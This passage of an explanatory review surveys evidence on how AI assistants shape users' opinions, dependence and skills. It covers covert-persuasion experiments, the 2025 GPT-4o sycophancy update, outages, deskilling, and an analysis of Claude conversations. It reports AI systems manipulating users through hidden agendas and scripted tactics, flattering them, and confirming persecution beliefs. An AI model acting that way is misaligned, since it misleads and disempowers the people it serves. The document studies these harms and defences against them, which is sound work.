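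On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions also shifted views more than the list of arguments did, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. Even the people who accepted no suggestions, about 30 per cent, moved toward the assistant's position. But they chose not to accept suggestions rather than being randomly assigned to do so, so they may have differed from the others before they started writing.

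In the second experiment, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards the assistant's, while those of the control group did not. Warning some people about the bias before they wrote, and telling others immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

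According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of participants who received AI suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced. This is the kind of unnoticed influence that worries Buijsman and colleagues. It also supports Rosenberg's claim that influence can come with help people asked for. But everyone in these experiments was writing about the issue on which the assistant was biased, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

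### Eight weeks with a hidden agenda

The closest test of an everyday assistant is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They built a general chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 users at random. For the next eight weeks, some used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of this group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

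Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would correspond to about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for open persuasion. Velez and colleagues note that small effects could still matter in a close election or if many people were nudged in the same direction. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hidden persuasion estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on votes could be zero.

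The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity was not the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as the others, but their views changed no more.

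On the five-point scale, hidden persuasion moved people by 0.05 points, about a tenth as much as the writing assistant did. A likely reason is that the writing task presented everyone with the disputed issue and the survey followed immediately. An assistant's bias may therefore matter most when it concerns the user's current task.

That is less reassuring about shopping than about politics. The sales representative may never mention basic income to her glasses, but they could make a paid suggestion every time she asks where to eat. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products. Labels reading "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering. This result suggests that Rosenberg's proposal to announce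 sponsored speech might not protect wearers much, though it would inconvenience them little.

The field experiment also tested whether people abandon a manipulative assistant. Users of the chatbot with the hidden agenda rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but only by 0.11 to 0.13 SD. They did not trust it less or use it significantly less during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also annoy more of them. The open conversation, for example, made people feel 1.55 SD more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

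Velez and colleagues' result may underestimate what a determined company could do. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, which they deliberately kept restrained, and did not train a model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. But the researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move, so the shifts might have been even smaller on more familiar political issues.

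### Bias without a persuader

An AI can change people's judgments even if nobody has given it anything to promote. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed 32.7 per cent of their answers when the AI disagreed, but only 0.3 per cent when it agreed.

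If an AI leans one way, the revisions people make to agree with it do not cancel out. Suppose a person calls 100 groups of faces sad and 100 happy, and the AI calls 65 per cent of each set sad. It contradicts 65 of her happy answers and 35 of her sad ones. If she changes 32.7 per cent of the contradicted answers in each set, about 21 answers become sad and 11 become happy, leaving her with roughly 110 sad answers out of 200.

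Glickman and Sharot found that interacting with a biased AI made people's judgments more biased, and that this effect was stronger than when people interacted with other people. If a developer trained the next model on those people's answers, it could pass the stronger bias on to new users, even those who had never met anyone from the original group. Testing one user would not reveal this system-level risk.

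In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI recommendations that matched people's gender stereotypes strengthened them, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed them. Because people are willing to follow the AI, the direction of its recommendations matters more, whether or not anyone chose it.

AI assistants can also influence people through flattery, without having a position of their own. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), which found that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility or mend a quarrel, and more trusting of the AI.

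### A dog that barks at manipulation

General warnings failed to protect users of the writing assistant, and Williams-Ceci wondered whether people need help while they are being influenced. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar idea with AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative tactic. The dog names the suspected tactic and asks a question about the conversation, but leaves the decision to the user.

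In the test, 150 Americans planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that had instructions to use ten manipulative tactics along the way. It might flatter the user, claim to remember the smell of bread, or praise a hotel warmly while giving its rival one plain sentence. The researchers counted how often people followed the suggestions that came with these tactics:

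| Help that people received | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| A warning during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of those who had this warning. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits from the other designs. The compulsory reply did not clearly help, although Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found that making people think reduced over-reliance on AI advice. The results may differ because their experiment involved separate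 decisions, whereas having to reply in the middle of a long conversation distracts people from it.

People can resist manipulation without reporting it. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the scripted tactics, and those who received the effective warning reported no greater awareness of them. Conversely, in an experiment by Werner and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. A survey that asks whether users have noticed manipulation is therefore a poor measure of whether it affects them.

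The dog also barked at messages that were supposed to be harmless. In the group with the effective warning, it missed about one of the ten scripted tactics and raised about four false alarms, so roughly one alarm in three was false. False alarms could make people suspicious of good advice, but the main measure would not detect this effect because it covers only suggestions that came with a manipulative tactic. Participants also did not have to pay for the hotel, and they might have compared the ratings more carefully if they had.

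Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor can itself be used to manipulate users. A system that reads every conversation could also identify which users are easiest to steer. They want monitors to run on the user's device and be independently audited, but their prototype sent conversations to the researchers' server.

Teaching people how AI works is another possible defence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training before a chatbot tried to persuade them. In a scenario about a donation, the chatbot succeeded with 36 of 52 people who had done this and 41 of 54 who had not. The difference could easily be due to chance. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, a simpler habit that his experiments did not test.

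Auditors could look for bias directly, without relying on users to notice it. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor could send it the same questions over time and look for a change. An auditor who reviewed 100 typical conversations with their chatbot would expect about three to mention basic income. Such audits should work for an agenda that affects many users in the same direction. An assistant that steers each user differently would be much harder to detect, because the auditor would need access to the private conversations or a convincing imitation of each user.

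### How long the effects last

Many of these experiments paid participants for their attention and measured their opinions minutes later. An effect seen in one session may fade within days, or competing influences may cancel it, which is a serious reason not to treat a shift on a survey as a lasting change of mind.

The evidence suggests that most effects shrink but do not disappear immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In a separate part of their field experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This shifted opinions by 0.168 SD, and 60 per cent of the shift (0.101 SD) remained three weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that only 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained at follow-up. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious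 Myths* (2025) found that within two months an AI conversation lost much of its advantage over a textbook in correcting false beliefs, although both still did better than no correction.

Two studies found that the effects of talking to a chatbot had not faded after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on AI conversations meant to make them more aware that they might be wrong, and the full benefit remained. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgments and to a neutral one. The gap between the two chatbots' effects grew slightly, from 0.107 to 0.128 on the study's index, but the study had only about 50 participants, so this growth may be due to chance.

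An assistant that someone wears every day can also try to persuade them repeatedly. The effect of each conversation fades, which limits the assistant's total influence but does not remove it. Suppose each persuasive conversation has the same effect and 40 per cent of it remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total effect levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it levels off at about five times the effect of a single conversation.

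Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of this kind. However, even the third of participants with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment did not test frequent repetition. The effect may fade quickly. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, it was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the last week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

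Even if an AI's influence on people's opinions fades, they may already have given money because of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI raised more in real donations than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to donate, but the original donations had already gone to charity.

Rival influences may partly explain why the effect in the field experiment was small, because participants spent those eight weeks among their usual friends, news and advertisements. None of the experiments described here gave people two assistants with opposite biases, so they cannot show how completely such influences cancel out. Opposing political campaigns may well cancel each other out, but competing brands of glasses would not if they all ran on one model with the same bias.

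## What deployed systems, incident records and surveys show

For a few days in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the assistant too ready to agree with users around the world. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

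The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Williams and colleagues produced a similar result in simulation when they trained a model on its users' approval.

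OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the new version anyway.

A small trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the update led one user in 100,000 to quit a job or stop a treatment on impulse. A trial with 10,000 users would have a 90 per cent chance of including nobody affected, but 300 million users would include about 3,000 such people. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, though not all would have used it during those few days.

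This episode is among the closest available evidence of a system-level risk. One change to a shared model altered the advice that a vast number of people received, without the service breaking down. A user who noticed that the assistant was being unusually nice could not have known that it was treating everyone else the same way. Sharing a model also helped, because one repair fixed the problem for all users within about a day.

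The evidence shows that people were exposed to the model's behavior, but not that it harmed them. OpenAI describes how the model behaved but does not report how many people acted on its advice. Because the model agreed with each user's views, it may have pushed their opinions further apart without changing the average.

### What happens when the service stops

An outage is the other kind of event that affects many users at once. It takes the assistant away from all of them at a time they didn't choose, so it comes close to a natural test of dependence.

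The simplest measure of an outage is the number of complaints. ChatGPT drew roughly 68,000 on 2 December 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, which uses data from Downdetector, a website where people report faults. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had almost no reports in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first three months of 2026. Much of that rise came from growth in the number of users.

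ChatGPT has become more reliable by this measure. Reports on a typical day fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, while weekly users grew from about 500 million to more than 900 million, so the rate fell from about 4.3 reports per million users to 1.3. But the reports do not show what people were unable to do, so a failure that left a nurse in difficulty counts the same as one that interrupted a student's request for a poem.

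Stock markets provide better data because they record people's trades minute by minute. Singapore Management University describes a study which found that trading fell markedly about 30 minutes after ChatGPT outages began. The fall was sharper for companies that had released news that day. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of information, because trading should have dropped at once if they had been using it to place orders.

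Xiaoxue He (2026) found in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that small private investors traded 5.6 per cent fewer shares and made 6.3 per cent fewer trades during outages. The result held on days without company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect.

A fall in trading during a ChatGPT outage does not necessarily mean that investors depend on it. Those who wait for it to come back may be able to trade without it, and may even be better off for waiting. Trading could also fall because the same fault disrupts brokers or news sites. In November 2025, for example, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT along with many other sites.

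Still, a test of a single investor could not have found this effect, because it appears only when thousands of people lose the same tool at once. It also affects people who have never used ChatGPT, because they have fewer buyers and sellers to trade with. The title of He's paper refers to herding, in which many investors make the same trades. The outage results show that investors share a tool, but not that it leads them to the same conclusions.

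Programmers lost ChatGPT for longer in spring 2023, when Italy blocked it for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses such a sudden loss of access to study open-source developers. Their skill acquisition fell by 8.4 per cent without ChatGPT, the opposite of what people who warn of deskilling would predict. But the researchers measured skill by whether developers used new programming languages. With ChatGPT, a developer can produce working code in a language she barely understands, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment showed how little people may learn that way. ChatGPT was also only a few months old in spring 2023, so few people had had time to lose skills they already had.

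### Giving up AI on purpose

Planned breaks from AI reveal more about what people find hard. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Most were students, and the others included a junior developer, an English teacher and a DJ.

The ten participants managed without AI, but they worked differently. Some postponed tasks until after the study. Others worked overtime or accepted lower standards, and one stopped correcting her English in emails to her professor. A developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. All ten believed that AI had held back their skills. Several enjoyed the break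 because the work felt more like their own.

Oh and colleagues interpret most of these difficulties as signs that people have reorganised their work around AI, rather than as a personal failing or a loss of skill. That is plausible for someone who planned a day too full to finish unaided, but less convincing for the developer. Because the researchers chose people who scored as frequent and dependent users, the study cannot show how common such problems are. Unlike in an outage, everyone around the ten participants still had AI. One said that people who do not use it are "the only one losing out", and another's professor told him to get paperwork done with it. In an outage, their colleagues and competitors would have slowed down too, which would have reduced the pressure on each participant but left nobody to pick up the work.

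In a larger experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely and saw more of other people. More than 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks, so the effect did not come mainly from giving up an AI companion. One possible reason for it is that people without AI have to ask each other for help. Several of the Korean participants had stopped asking because they feared being a nuisance, and two of them found human help better than AI when they tried it.

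Everyone in the American experiment had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would lose their jobs without it would have refused, so the experiment probably left out the most dependent users. The less dependent users it included may benefit more easily from a break.

### Conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call all three "situational disempowerment".

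To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type of risk. It also looked for evidence that the risk had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the AI had written.

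| What the model found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% | 5,000 |

Severe risks of false beliefs were more common than severe risks of the other two types. In some of the worst conversations, the AI used words such as "CONFIRMED" when telling people that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, choosing the emojis and specifying how many hours to wait before sending. Some users later regretted such messages and said "it wasn't me".

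The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. These figures could miss deskilling among programmers, because Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to perceive the world accurately or to live by their values. For the same reason, the figures would exclude the sales representative who cannot find her way without her glasses.

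The rates could be too high, because the model was used to detect something very rare. If it wrongly rated four harmless conversations in 10,000 as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.076 per cent. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the right answer for all but the severe cases.

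The counts could also be too low. The first model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back and tell it. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their counts of actual harm as a minimum. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, though the findings don't reflect well on the company.

A rate per conversation is also hard to convert into a rate per person. Someone who has 20 conversations a week has 1,040 a year. If every conversation carried the same 0.076 per cent chance of a severe risk, about 55 per cent of such people would encounter one within a year. If all the risk fell on 1 per cent of users, each of them would have about 80 conversations with a severe risk a year, and the other 99 per cent would have none. The second case, which would call for a different remedy, is probably closer to the truth because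 these conversations often involve people in distress.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those that put the user at moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. OpenAI had added this kind of signal to GPT-4o's training. The share of rated conversations with such risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the people who send in ratings may have changed too, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

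### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after.

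The 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If this drop reflects a loss of skill, doctors who had got used to AI would, when working without it, miss adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients. Patients examined during an outage would then be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the system.

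Researchers randomly assigned AI use in the experiments on fractions and programming, but not here, so something else may explain the fall in detection. The centres were much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have been different. The detection rate for examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved before they had it. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, this suggests at least part of the fall came from the workload or the patients.

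The centres used the examination date to decide which patients would have AI, so the doctors could not simply have kept the difficult cases for themselves. But three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse.

### Programmers who produce more

Software companies keep detailed records of who wrote which code, so programming has some of the best data on AI use at work, though almost all of it is about output.

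*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring about code quality. The order itself may explain some of the increase, because developers told to double their output can work longer hours or split one change into two without AI.

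Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). The need for people to review, test and combine the code may be holding releases back. Alternatively, developers who adopt AI may be the ones starting ambitious projects that take longer to release. Downloads also depend on what customers want, not only on how much software there is.

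In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) analysed 43 weeks of records on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another, because heavy users of AI may be better or keener engineers than others. They also adjusted for time spent coding, because engineers may use AI most in busy weeks. Engineers completed more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot more, though the gains tailed off at high levels of use. This result depends on the assumption that nothing else important differed between those weeks. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Copilot.

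These three do not measure the programmers' work without AI, so they do not show whether the programmers have lost any skill. They do show how a company could become dependent on AI even if its programmers have lost none. Suppose a company's programmers produce twice as much with AI, and the company promises customers new features at that rate. On a day without AI, it would deliver half of what it had promised, even though its programmers could code as well as ever. If its rivals bought the same model, losing access to it would make them all miss their deadlines at the same time.

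### Counting incidents

Incident databases cover a much wider range of AI systems. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm from AI, and Ibrahim and colleagues searched its 1,339 reports for signs of over-reliance between 2015 and 2025. They defined over-reliance as relying on an AI system without adequately checking, supervising or questioning it. Three language models read each report, and an incident counted only if all three agreed. One researcher then checked the models' ratings.

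One well-known incident of this kind is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. The number of such incidents grew over the decade as AI spread, and their share of all incidents did not fall. Because the total number of reports also grew, the rising count does not show that people have become more careless. Requiring all three models to agree will also have excluded some genuine cases.

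The greater difficulty is that only some mistakes are reported. If a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing lawyers look for it, the judge complains in public and a newspaper prints the story. If the sales representative's glasses put the wrong delivery date in a letter, her client rings up and she apologises. Suppose that each kind of mistake happens 1,000 times, and that one in ten of the lawyers' mistakes reaches the database but only one in 1,000 of the sales representatives'. The database would contain 100 reports about lawyers and one about sales representatives. The loss of a skill over five years would not appear at all, because it is too gradual to be reported as an incident.

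Incident counts also don't show how many people each incident affected. A legal brief with six invented cases counts as one incident, and so does a fault that reaches millions of users. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records an outage in July 2026 that drew more than 2,000 complaints and lasted less than an hour. The entry describes what failed, but a system-level risk depends on what users could not do during the outage. To estimate that, an incident database would need to record how many people relied on the system and whether they had an alternative.

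### How many people wear AI glasses

Most of this evidence comes from assistants on a screen, because wearable ones are still much less common. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses with Meta, reported in February 2026 that it had sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, compared with about two million in the previous two years combined. Even if all of those roughly nine million pairs were still in use, there would be about one for every hundred weekly ChatGPT users. But the glasses are now a consumer product, and their sales grew rapidly in 2025.

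Meta sells the glasses, but Reality Labs, the division that develops them and Meta's virtual-reality headsets, lost about $19 billion in 2025. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. In December 2025, the company began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its platforms, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. TechCrunch reported that the data used could include recordings and pictures that the AI in the glasses had analysed.

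This falls well short of the influence loop that Rosenberg describes, because the advertisements appear on Facebook or Instagram, not in the glasses, and the wearer can see that they are advertisements. But the company already has a device that picks up what its wearer sees and hears, a profile of her interests, and advertisers who pay to influence her. It could choose to connect these more closely, and it has a financial reason to consider doing so because the division that makes the glasses loses billions of dollars a year.

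### What experts worry about

Surveys cover risks that are too new or develop too slowly to appear in other records. However, they record people's judgments rather than harms, so a ranking shows how worried people are about a risk, and a low ranking does not show that they are safe from it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "overreliance & unsafe use" came eighth out of 24 risks when all the experts chose the three that concerned them most. It came twentieth when people with relevant expertise estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years. The panel still gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

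The low rank may partly reflect how the study measured severity. Experts had to consider ten kinds of harm, including deaths, damage to property, financial losses and violations of privacy. Lost skills and dependence were not on the list, so an expert who feared that doctors would forget how to diagnose had to express this as one of the listed harms, such as deaths or financial losses. The five-year horizon also leaves out much of the harm from slow risks. If companies stopped training junior staff today, the shortage of experts would mostly appear after 2030.

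The study has no separate category for manipulation, so it gives it no rank. Disinformation and influence, which covers the manipulation of public opinion, was a top-three concern for 22.1 per cent of experts. Dangerous capabilities, which includes an AI's ability to persuade and manipulate, was a top-three concern for 21.6 per cent. Scams that target one person's beliefs come under fraud, and the exploitation of users' trust comes under over-reliance. An assistant that steers its wearer towards a sponsor's restaurant could fall under several of these categories without being any expert's main concern.

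The experts considered providers of computing power, cloud services and data the least vulnerable of all the groups involved in AI, and gave them comparatively little responsibility for the risks. That assessment fits most of the 24 risks, but it fits a common-mode failure less well. If a fault at one cloud provider disables a dozen brands of glasses, a repair or backup at that provider would help most.

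The Delphi study took place between September and November 2025. Its participants had no known record as forecasters, and 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues.

### What companies and researchers mention

If experts are fairly concerned about over-reliance, large companies hardly mention it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and noted which of the same 24 risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged none. The most common was discrimination, at 41 per cent. The categories closest to dependence and manipulation did worse:

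| Category | What it includes | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Targeted manipulation of beliefs or behaviour | 29% | 11.0% |
| Disinformation and influence | Manipulation of politics and public opinion | 12% | 3.9% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | Emotional or material dependence | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | Handing key decisions to AI | 4% | 0.4% |
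| Dangerous capabilities | An AI's own ability to manipulate | 4% | 0.4% |

The companies mostly acknowledge manipulation by criminals and propagandists, which may harm them too. They say less about dependence on AI, which many of them sell or require their staff to use. But what a company discloses is weak evidence of what it does. A bank may have an excellent plan for the failure of its AI supplier and see no reason to publish it, while another may copy a paragraph about over-reliance into its annual report and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues could also include only listed companies, which leaves out several of the leading AI developers.

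In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard report that technical researchers pay even less attention to deskilling. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with effects on thinking or mental health, and none with deskilling. They also searched technical documents on seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found that developers had considered hate speech and misuse from early on but had said little about deskilling or addiction.

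The keyword search supports their claim that the field overlooks the risk, but it misses papers that study the same problem under another name, such as skill formation. It also did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where much of the research on how people use AI appears. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer to study harms they can identify in a single piece of text. An insult is visible in a model's output, while the effect of the model's help on a user's writing may take years to detect. They present this as an impression, but it fits the design of most safety tests, which examine the model and not the person using it.

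### What the public thinks

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. People were widely aware of failures they could see in an answer, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those that began with how a company had designed or released the system. This makes it harder for users to warn others about system-level risks. In April 2025, for example, ChatGPT users could see that an answer was gushing, but they couldn't see that a new reward signal had caused it.

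For *Understanding Perception of Human Augmentation* (2023), Villa, Niess and colleagues surveyed 506 people from Colombia, Germany, Japan and the United States about how they regard people who are augmented. Each respondent read a story about meeting a man with an artificial eye, artificial legs or a brain implant. In some versions he had a disability, and in others he wanted abilities beyond the normal human range.

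People rated the man with the brain implant the most dangerous, at 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.98 for the artificial eye and 2.91 for the artificial legs. All three scores are below the midpoint, so the unease was mild. The brain implant also raised the most doubt about whether the man was still in charge of his augmentation. Whether he had a disability affected the danger ratings at least as much as the type of augmentation did. Men without a disability averaged 3.31, and men with one averaged 2.83.

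The respondents' views on regulation depended on how the researchers asked. When they had to choose, 52.7 per cent preferred regulated access over access for all, but on a seven-point scale the average answer in every country leaned towards making augmentations available to everyone. In separate interviews with 16 people, some worried about what augmented people might do to those around them, for example by using an artificial eye to read a stranger's physical reactions. Such harm can occur even when the device works as intended. One interviewee wanted augmentations regulated like weapons.

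The survey reached people mainly through universities, and unpaid volunteers who spend half an hour answering questions about people with bionic augmentations may be unusually interested in the subject. It ran between June and September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The only cognitive augmentation it covered was a brain implant, which may frighten people more than glasses that draft letters, even if far more people will come to depend on the glasses.
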